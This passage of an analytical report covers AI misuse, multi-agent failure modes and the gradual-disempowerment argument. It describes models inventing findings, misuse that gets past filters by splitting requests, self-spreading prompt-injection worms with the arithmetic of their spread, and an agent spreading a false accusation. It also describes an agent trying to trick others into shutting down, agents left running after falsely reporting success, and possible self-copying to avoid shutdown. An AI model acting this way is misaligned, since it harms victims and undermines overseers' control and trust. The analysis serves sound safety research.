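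The part of the argument about the weapons that most worried Chan and colleagues is still the least tested. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research with possible military uses, but doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. One scientist spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu and got mostly clerical help, because the company's filters limited the work to its weakest models. Someone making a pathogen would also need a laboratory, materials and practical experience.

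### When labour gets cheaper

During one part of the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. At that rate, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else slowed them down. In this campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which slowed the operators because they had to check its results before using them.

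Cheaper labour also makes more victims profitable to attack. Suppose a fake invoice sent to a small manufacturer has a 1% chance of bringing in $10,000, or $100 on average. If researching the firm and writing the invoice takes $200 of somebody's time, the fraudster loses money and leaves such firms alone. If an agent does the same work equally well for $20, each attempt makes an average profit of $80, and 500 attempts make $40,000 on average. Anthropic concludes from its real cases that automation cuts the attacker's costs and leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets that used to be marginal become worthwhile.

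Saving labour helps an influence campaign only if a lack of labour was holding it back. The French advertising company could publish thousands of articles, but it couldn't make anyone read them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also found no breakthrough for influence campaigns. In Anthropic's cases, the propaganda that reached the widest real audience went out through state media, which already had listeners.

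Nor does more automation necessarily mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic investigated, a person directed every step.

### Accomplices who might refuse

A large crime used to need accomplices, who want a share and may refuse, boast or go to the police. The French-speaking activist, working alone, used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

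Delegation may also weaken the principal's own scruples. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do, which is how people normally instruct agents. But cheating in an experiment is very different from robbing a company, so the result is better evidence about people who cut corners than about committed criminals.

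Like a human accomplice, a model can refuse to help. Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. A model that sees one piece at a time may miss the purpose of the job, which a human accomplice who spends months on it will usually work out.

### The first model at OpenAI's critical level

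Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The cases may therefore understate how much current systems could help a criminal who got full use of them.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. The second criterion is close to what Chan and colleagues forecast.

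Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

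These results show what the model can do, but not what criminals have done with AI. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attack worked only for someone who already had a valid login. Google told the maker about the flaw, possibly before anyone used it, and the criminals' own mistakes had probably hampered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

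According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days after announcing it, but initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. In tests that tried to get round its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, and someone whose first request fails can try another.

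### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic argues that releasing models that can do this is justified because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign. Google uses AI agents to find software flaws and repair them automatically.

Attackers can still gain more than defenders when both have the same tools. Suppose a software maker publishes a patch. Attackers take 10 days to work out the flaw by studying the patch, and a typical company takes 14 days to install it, so the company is exposed for four days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 13 days. Writing the patch faster doesn't help, because the delay is in the company's own testing and scheduling.

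Defenders also have advantages, since they can examine their code before anyone else sees it and a single repair can protect every customer who installs it. A large software company is well placed to use both. A small manufacturer with no security staff benefits less from a better tool, and it is also the kind of target that becomes worth attacking when attacks cost less. Defenders could easily gain more than attackers at the large company and less at the small one. Reports of disrupted campaigns can't show which side gains more overall, because they don't count the attacks that better defences prevented.

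Safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work. They may also stop long-running tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Measures aimed at the user

A company has good reason to fix an agent that is unreliable or easy to hijack, but a person or company that deliberately uses an agent to do harm has no such incentive to make it safer. Someone else, usually the model's provider, therefore has to restrict what the agent can do.

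Providers have difficulty filtering out dangerous requests because many are ambiguous. A security engineer and a burglar may both ask how to exploit a flaw, and the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. When malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 95 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

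When developers know who their users are, they can more easily decide how much access to give each one. Anthropic lets verified security professionals keep using its models for work that its filters might otherwise block, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. For advanced biology, Anthropic concludes that restricting access to trusted users is the only safe way to offer the most capable models. Chan and colleagues add that the authorities can hold users to account for harm only if they can identify them.

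Providers can also spot preparations that no victim could see. Anthropic closed an account used to produce articles for the French company's fake news sites before the sites had built a real audience. But someone who splits up a project can make each request look harmless. To detect this, the provider has to connect many sessions, which means keeping records of what its customers do and reducing the privacy of the innocent majority.

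Determined users can get round all of this to some extent. The activist spent a month using access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared to be theirs. Other people buy access through resellers that hide who they are. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of one such service, whose customers included virologists at military institutions, but the operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to a more permissive model. One company's restrictions are therefore much more effective if its competitors have them too.

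### Where open-weight models escape

Most of these measures fail with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. There is no account to close, no provider sees the requests, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Banning a user can do little to stop a system that already runs on other models. One developer used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. When Anthropic closed the developer's account, it disrupted the engineering work but left the system running.

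Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power could help oversee large deployments that no model provider runs. These companies might notice a customer running thousands of agents, but not someone with a single powerful machine at home. Some of the features that make open-weight models hard to oversee also make them useful to defenders. A hospital's security team, for example, can use one without waiting for approval or sending confidential files to another company.

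If open-weight models reach the level of capability that OpenAI now restricts, the restriction will have delayed attackers' access to it. The value of that delay will depend largely on how many flaws defenders have repaired by then and whether the small manufacturers have installed the repairs.

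## What changes when agents act on one another

Suppose the company's bearings supplier also puts an agent in charge of sales. As a sensible precaution, the purchasing agent orders extra stock whenever delivery times lengthen. The sales agent honestly quotes longer delivery times whenever orders rise. After one busy week the quoted times go up, so the purchasing agent orders more, which pushes the times up again. The company ends up with a warehouse full of bearings it doesn't need, although neither agent made a mistake.

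In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

Both bearings agents could have passed every test their owners gave them, because a test of one agent usually keeps everything else fixed. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or act on the same environment, so each agent is part of the conditions the others work in. Good goals don't remove the problem, because two agents that faithfully serve different principals will still clash wherever their principals' interests conflict.

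A group of agents can also do things that no member can do alone. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and confidential prices but can't send anything out passes Simon Willison's test for data theft risk. If it can leave notes for a second agent that sends email, the two together fail the test.

Groups of people have these problems too. Reid and colleagues point out that companies have long managed imperfect staff by separating duties and keeping records, and can extend those practices to agents. But agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, thousands of copies can share one flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

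### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures according to what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. The researchers trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

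Conflict arises when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents shared a resource such as a lake full of fish. An agent gains by catching more, but if they all do, the fish die out. Of the 15 language models tested, the best kept the resource from running out in only 54% of runs. More capable agents may not solve this problem, because they may just catch more fish.

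Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms somebody else. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that, in research by Assad and colleagues, margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues cite the same researchers for a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. The algorithms were not language-model agents and had no way to discuss prices, but an algorithm can learn from experience alone that rivals soon match a price cut and often follow a price rise.

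The companies that deploy colluding agents usually profit from the collusion, so they have little reason to look for it. If the agents of several bearings suppliers settled on a high price, the buyer's agent could compare every quote correctly and still overpay.

### How errors travel

In a cascade, one agent's error becomes the next agent's starting point. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking any single version might well miss. A newer model would probably lose less, but nothing in such a chain restores a lost fact.

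Sometimes the error gains credibility as it passes between agents. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Asked to look it up, a Claude Sonnet model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

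Agents can also spread a lie that someone tells them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. In a later test, a researcher impersonated one agent's owner and told it that a named man was planning violence. The agent emailed a warning to its whole contact list within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended.

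Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand work to each other on forms with fixed fields. If a purchasing agent leaves the delivery date blank, the payment agent can then stop and ask for it, whereas it would be more likely to guess if the date were missing from a paragraph of text. This would prevent many ordinary misunderstandings. In research by Cemri and colleagues, breakdowns between agents accounted for about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. But a date can be filled in and still be wrong, so somebody still has to compare the final result with the original request.

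### Ten agents with one weakness

A company might ask ten agents to check each invoice, reasoning that they are unlikely to all be wrong. If each agent fails on 1% of invoices, the value of having ten depends on whether they fail on the same ones.

| | Failures are independent | All failures have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per invoice | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 9.6% | 1% |
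| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1% |

The ten agents would almost never all approve a bad invoice if their failures were independent, but they would do so once in a hundred invoices if the failures had a shared cause. In that case, the nine extra agents would add only cost. For example, if all ten use the same model and it misreads British dates, their agreement about a British date is no evidence that they read it correctly.

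Language models' errors partly overlap. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance on questions with few possible answers. Discussion can make shared errors more likely, because models tend to move towards the majority's view. Reid and colleagues suggest collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others', and using a mixture of models.

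A mixture of models helps most when agents check one another's work, but it can increase the risk when any one agent can do the damage alone. In the middle row of the table, the shared cause gives the better result. If ten agents can each make payments on their own, a thief needs to fool only one of them, and ten different models give the thief ten different sets of weaknesses to try.

### The 2010 flash crash

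On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, largely because of high-frequency trading algorithms. Later studies concluded that these algorithms did not cause the crash, but researchers widely accept that they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Automated traders can create a feedback loop in which one program's sale lowers the price, which leads other programs to sell.

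Purchasing agents could do the same in reverse. Suppose thousands of them read about a fire at a bearings factory and double their orders on the same morning. Prices jump, and the agents treat the higher prices as evidence of a shortage and order more. Each may be acting prudently for its own company. If most run on the same model, they are more likely to react alike.

In two respects, an ordinary market should be calmer than the stock market was. Trading algorithms act in fractions of a second, whereas a language-model agent may take minutes over an order and the bearings take days to arrive, so people have longer to notice. The agent might also look up how serious the fire was, which a simple trading program can't do.

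But exchanges could halt stock trading, and did so briefly during the flash crash, and the loss proved temporary. Nobody can halt the trade in bearings. Reid and colleagues propose delays before orders take effect and automatic pauses when too many agents act at once, but both need an operator with authority over the market. The flash crash is good evidence that automated reactions can make a disturbance much larger, but it is little evidence of how often purchasing agents would do so.

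### Messages that copy themselves

The fraudster's email to the purchasing agent attacked one company. If an attacker also instructs the agent to forward the injected instruction to other agents, the attack can spread without further work from the attacker.

Experiments in 2024 showed that malicious prompts can spread from one AI agent to another. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a laboratory worm named after one that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It spread between AI email assistants by getting each one to include the malicious prompt in its messages. Gu and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million agents and showed that one doctored image could eventually compromise them all. The number of rounds needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles each round, it passes a million after 20 rounds. Lee and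 Tiwari showed that a prompt could copy itself between agents using text alone. The models in these experiments are old now, so the success rates are out of date, but the way the attacks spread does not depend on a particular model.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Suppose an infected purchasing agent sends the message to 20 other agents and each has a 6% chance of obeying it:

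20 × 0.06 = 1.2

Because 1.2 is more than 1, the outbreak tends to grow. An outbreak that starts with one agent produces about six new infections in the tenth round, on average, and about 9,000 in the fiftieth. Now suppose every agent has a filter that blocks half of the successful attacks:

20 × 0.03 = 0.6

Each round is now smaller than the last, and an outbreak reaches an average of only 2.5 agents, including the first. A filter that misses half of all attacks is a poor defence for any one company, but it can end an epidemic if everyone uses it. It would no longer be enough if agents began writing to 40 others instead of 20, because each infected agent would again infect an average of 1.2 others.

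Even when each infected agent infects 1.2 others on average, an outbreak that starts with a single agent dies out by chance about two times in three. An attacker who starts with ten agents cuts that chance to about 2%. The calculation assumes that all agents are alike and that each message reaches an agent that isn't already infected. A few agents with thousands of contacts could keep an outbreak going even if the typical agent infects too few others to sustain it.

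The best current models would make such an attack much harder. If attempts succeeded only 0.1% of the time, as in the tests of Claude Fable 5.1, each infected agent would have to write to more than 1,000 others to keep the outbreak growing. But many agents run on weaker models, and an attacker can write a message specifically for those.

Shapira and colleagues found a slower route. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added invented holidays on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

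An agent in the same study refused to take part in a more obvious attack. A researcher asked it to publish a fake system update containing disguised instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address, but the agent decoded the instructions and recognized their purpose. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Agents can therefore spread warnings through the same links that spread attacks, but these individual cases don't show which is more common.

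### Agents left running

Some agents can start other agents to help with a job. Commercial coding agents already do this, giving parts of a task to several helpers at once. If an agent starts three helpers and each new helper starts three more, there will be 120 helpers after four rounds, and the person who made the original request may not know about any of them.

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a helper to watch suppliers' prices, and the manager later shuts the purchasing agent down. The helper keeps running unless the scaffolding passes the shutdown command on to it, and it may still have a login and permission to reserve stock. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown command that reaches every sub-agent, a time limit on each one, and a cap on how many can run. They also recommend giving a helper only part of its parent's authority. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to make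 payments could start a helper that is.

In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents left much simpler processes running. A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep an eye on a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages but didn't tell them when to stop, and they continued for at least nine days. In that time they used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, at trivial cost, and designed a system for coordinating with each other.

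That test grew out of an earlier incident in which the agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation. Their owner panicked and took one of them down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions in the study, and the agents rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted.

More seriously, an agent might copy itself, obtain its own computing power and avoid shutdown. Reid and colleagues think a company can reduce this risk by capping spending and choosing less capable models, but that it is mainly up to AI developers and safety researchers to judge when a model has become able to do these things.

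### One organisation, several or none

The same failure can be easy or almost impossible to correct, depending on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations in their August 2026 study for the Australian government.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Failures that become prominent | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A manufacturer's own stock, purchasing and payment agents | Cascades, false agreement, forgotten sub-agents | The manufacturer, which can inspect and stop all of them |
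| Several, under shared rules | Buyers' and sellers' agents on one marketplace | Collusion, overuse of shared resources, deals that a principal did not approve | Each company for its own agent; the marketplace for rules, joint tests and pauses |
| No common authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Fake identities, tampered public tools, attacks that spread between strangers | Each company can protect only its own agent; the rest depends on voluntary standards |

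Each setting in the table also has the problems of the rows above it, so a marketplace has cascades as well as collusion. Within one company, an investigator can read every agent's log. On a marketplace, the supplier holds half of the record and may not want to share it. On the open internet, the investigator may be unable to find out who owns the other agent. Even a complete record may not show who was at fault, because some harms come from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

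A company can also move down the table without meaning to. Suppose it builds a customer service agent and tests it with people. If customers then send their own agents to ask for refunds, the company is running a multi-agent system it has never tested. It can't simply ban those agents, since an agent can present itself as a person.

### What has happened outside experiments

The petrol prices and the flash crash involved real money, but the software was older and narrower than language-model agents, about which there is less evidence. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected their agents to one another, apart from coding tools that start their own worker agents. Agents that dealt with customers usually passed a whole case to another agent at once, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Most of the failures described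 here have therefore had little chance to occur in business. Companies also tend to keep small failures to themselves, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

Evidence from public sites, such as the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, is less precise. Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks in early 2026. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempted prompt injections there in 72 hours, 60 of which were copies of one post by the same account. People or their agents were therefore trying to hijack other agents in public, but the count doesn't measure how often they succeeded.

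It is also unclear how many independent parties were involved. When Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered agents, security researchers could trace only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. One person with 88 accounts can make a product look popular or a false claim look well supported. If the purchasing agent chose a supplier because dozens of other agents had recommended it, those agents might all belong to one person.

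## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

The manufacturer that stopped replacing its retiring buyers ended up with hardly anyone who could judge its purchases, although its agents had worked perfectly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. AI would take over more work and decisions, each step would look sensible at the time, and people would end up unable to steer the economy, culture or the state.

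They use "alignment" to mean how well something satisfies what people want, and apply the word to markets and governments as well as AI systems. A society full of well-aligned agents could therefore still become badly aligned itself.

### Six claims and two further premises

The argument in the paper has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems give people what they want fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
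2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people will have less influence of either sort, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
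5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

Much of this argument is conditional, so someone could accept all six claims and still expect nothing bad to happen. The claims become a forecast only with two further assumptions, that AI will replace people in most roles and that people won't stop or reverse the change in time. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement. They also argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state would make it hard to stop, though they believe people can still intervene.

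### What ties each system to people

A person who buys a coffee relies on farmers, hauliers and baristas, nearly all of whom work for their own reasons. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and most consumers earn the money they spend by working. If AI did the work, less money would reach people as wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would also lose their force, because an employer could replace the strikers with AI agents.

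Employers have several reasons to replace people with agents. A buyer takes years to train, while a company can copy an agent as often as it can pay for the computing. Payroll taxes and safety rules apply to the buyer but not to the agent. If a company expects agents to do its purchasing in five years, it also has little reason to train a buyer now, and a student has little reason to become one.

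Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas and customs as competing to spread. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful ideology can also spread, but it eventually runs out of followers if it ruins the communities that hold it. That limit would weaken if ideas could spread among AI systems without needing many human believers.

Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its replies, newspapers wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. The harm was small, and it was mostly people who spread the behaviour, so the case shows only that behaviour can pass between models through public writing.

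States need people to pay taxes, staff their offices and serve in their armies. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their subjects. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and policed the streets with machines would have less reason to fear its citizens or to educate them.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, give a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

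maximum = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and *ε* describes how strongly the taxable income from work responds to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of all income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If workers receive 10%, the maximum falls below 10%. The government could avoid bankruptcy by taxing capital or consumption instead, but its income would depend much less on whether its citizens had useful work.

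### Why the systems may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harmful influence through the same links that people usually expect to keep them in check. Voters can regulate companies, for example, and the press can embarrass ministers. But the tobacco industry also used its money for decades to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens come to depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. Protecting people's income is therefore different from protecting their influence. If the state polices what AI systems write and broadcast, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever is shaping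 their opinions. These examples don't show that every remedy fails.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live well, perhaps better than ever. People who are absolutely disempowered struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

Suppose people do 70% of the spending in an economy worth 100. The economy grows to 2,000 and their share falls to 10%. They now spend 200, nearly three times as much as before, but they direct only a tenth of what the economy does. Now suppose AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost five times as much. If people spent all their money on food and housing, their 200 would buy only what 40 bought before, a little over half of the 70 they started with.

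| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer while AI systems make most economic decisions | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on the wider culture | People can't follow most of the culture around them, or serve causes they don't understand |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what to pass and what the law means | The government treats people as a nuisance to manage, under laws they can't read |

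Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. They concede that this outcome isn't obviously bad in itself, but they would still count relative disempowerment in the economy as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose.

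Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if people lose wages and somebody or something also keeps outbidding them for land and energy. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a stage in which labour earns little but people are still the main consumers from a later one in which AI systems consume resources for themselves. The worst economic outcomes occur mainly in the later stage, which Irwin and colleagues say appears only in the most extreme forecasts.

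### A world of perfectly obedient agents

Suppose every company's agents obey every instruction correctly, cannot be hijacked, and stop as soon as a person tells them to. At the manufacturer, a manager still approves every order for bearings, which takes half a day. A rival lets its agent buy at once and gets the last cheap stock, so the manager starts approving only the large orders. Two years later, the manager only reads a monthly summary written by an agent. The board used to take six weeks to choose a factory site, but after losing two sites to faster companies, it accepts its agent's recommendation the same afternoon. The suppliers, the bank and the port are making the same changes for the same reasons.

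No agent has seized control, and each would hand its decisions back if asked, but a company that takes them back will be slower than its rivals. Competition could make human approval rare without any manager changing their mind. Suppose that companies whose agents act without human approval start with 5% of the market, and that their sales grow 10% a year relative to those of companies that require approval. They will have half the market after about 31 years and 95% after about 62. If managers copy successful rivals, the change will take much less time.

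This works only where human approval costs a company more than it brings in. A manager who stops one disastrous order a year may be worth the delay. But a company counts only the benefits it receives itself. If a person's judgement mostly protects the suppliers or the town, a company that pays for it will be at a disadvantage against its competitors. Each company also contributes so little to the overall loss of influence that it has little reason to worry about its own part, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

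The owners would still be formally in charge and could order their agents to put the town first, but only for as long as they were willing to lose money. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued more generally in 2015 that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition can still determine large-scale outcomes.

AI companies have described their own situation similarly. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, and a belief that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, AI leaders were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Companies that say this may also be excusing themselves, but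 their statements are what we would expect if the argument were right.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning could cause a slow catastrophe by making people better at getting what they can measure while the things they can't measure suffer. A purchasing agent, for instance, can cut spending on parts more easily than it can maintain suppliers' goodwill. Christiano doubted that disaster would come from a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise, but also feared that training would produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this second risk, because it doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

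*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a story similar to that of the obedient agents. In it, companies automate their work to move faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because deals with people take longer. Eventually the companies form a closed "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers, and they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People see this happening but can't agree on when to slow it down.

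In 2024, Critch went further and estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal belief, and it is much more specific than the general argument can support.

Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish between all humans losing power and power concentrating in a "coding elite". The distinction matters here because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Breaking up a dominant AI company would weaken an elite but create more competitors, and in the thought experiment competition removes people from decisions.

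### What gradual disempowerment is not

| Situation | Who ends up making the decisions | Must an AI disobey? | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegation | An agent, on terms its principal sets | No | The principal ends the arrangement |
| Unemployment | Mostly the same people as before | No | New jobs or public support |
| Concentration of power | A small group of people | No | Everyone else takes power back |
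| Sudden takeover | AI systems that have escaped control | Yes | People defeat them, if they still can |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many AI systems, with no person or group in charge | No | Competing companies and countries change course together |

Several of these risks could occur at once, and one could lead to another. For example, a small group might use obedient agents to take over a state whose citizens had already lost most of their influence.

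Unemployment is the easiest to confuse with disempowerment. Voters could stay firmly in control during mass unemployment, and people could lose influence under full employment if their jobs consisted of approving things nobody understands. The history of unemployment is still relevant, and Irwin and colleagues cite Engels' Pause, a period in Britain from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Displaced workers eventually recovered because the new factories needed their labor, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would happen again.

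Delegation is a problem only if people can't reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, a claim of permanent disempowerment needs a separate argument that people have no realistic way to regain control. The manufacturer could still hire buyers and spend three years training them. A whole country would find it harder to do the same while its rivals did not, but that doesn't make it impossible.

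### Whether people matter only because they are needed

One objection to the claim that social systems serve people fairly well is that they often haven't. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them terribly, so being needed is not enough to secure good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things, but they reply that even brutal systems depended on people. They argue that this dependence left people some influence and caused systems to collapse if they couldn't meet basic human needs. This protection is weaker than the word "alignment" suggests, but losing it could still be serious.

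The opposite objection may be stronger. Votes, laws and affection seem to protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great political influence in many democracies. Norway has remained a democracy while earning enormous sums from oil.

Pensioners, however, live among workers who are often their children and who expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still needs people to run its hospitals and police. No country has yet tried to protect its citizens' influence when it needed hardly any of them. The record of oil states is also more mixed than the argument suggests. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state provides generously for many of its citizens but gives them little political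 say, so it is a better example of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

Economists' standard reason to doubt that people will run out of work is the principle of comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. Under this principle, people can benefit from trading with a partner who is better at everything, because the partner's time is limited and worth most in certain jobs. If computing power stays scarce, agents will do the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But if an agent can do a buyer's job for $2 an hour, a company has little reason to pay a person $30 to do the same thing. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have warned that competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people.

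If everyone owned shares in AI companies, people could also live on the returns, and losing their wages might not matter much. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that ownership doesn't preserve power when technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began, but they lost their power to entrepreneurs. Suppose an owner spends part of the returns, so that their fortune grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 15%. After 20 years the fortune will be more than two and a half times as large, but its share of the economy will have fallen by about 84%.

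The aristocrats' decline illustrates relative disempowerment well, because they lost influence but most of them didn't starve. Capital therefore seems a reasonable defence against poverty for those who have it, as long as the state enforces their property rights, but it is a much poorer defence against losing influence.

### Whether loyal assistants would help

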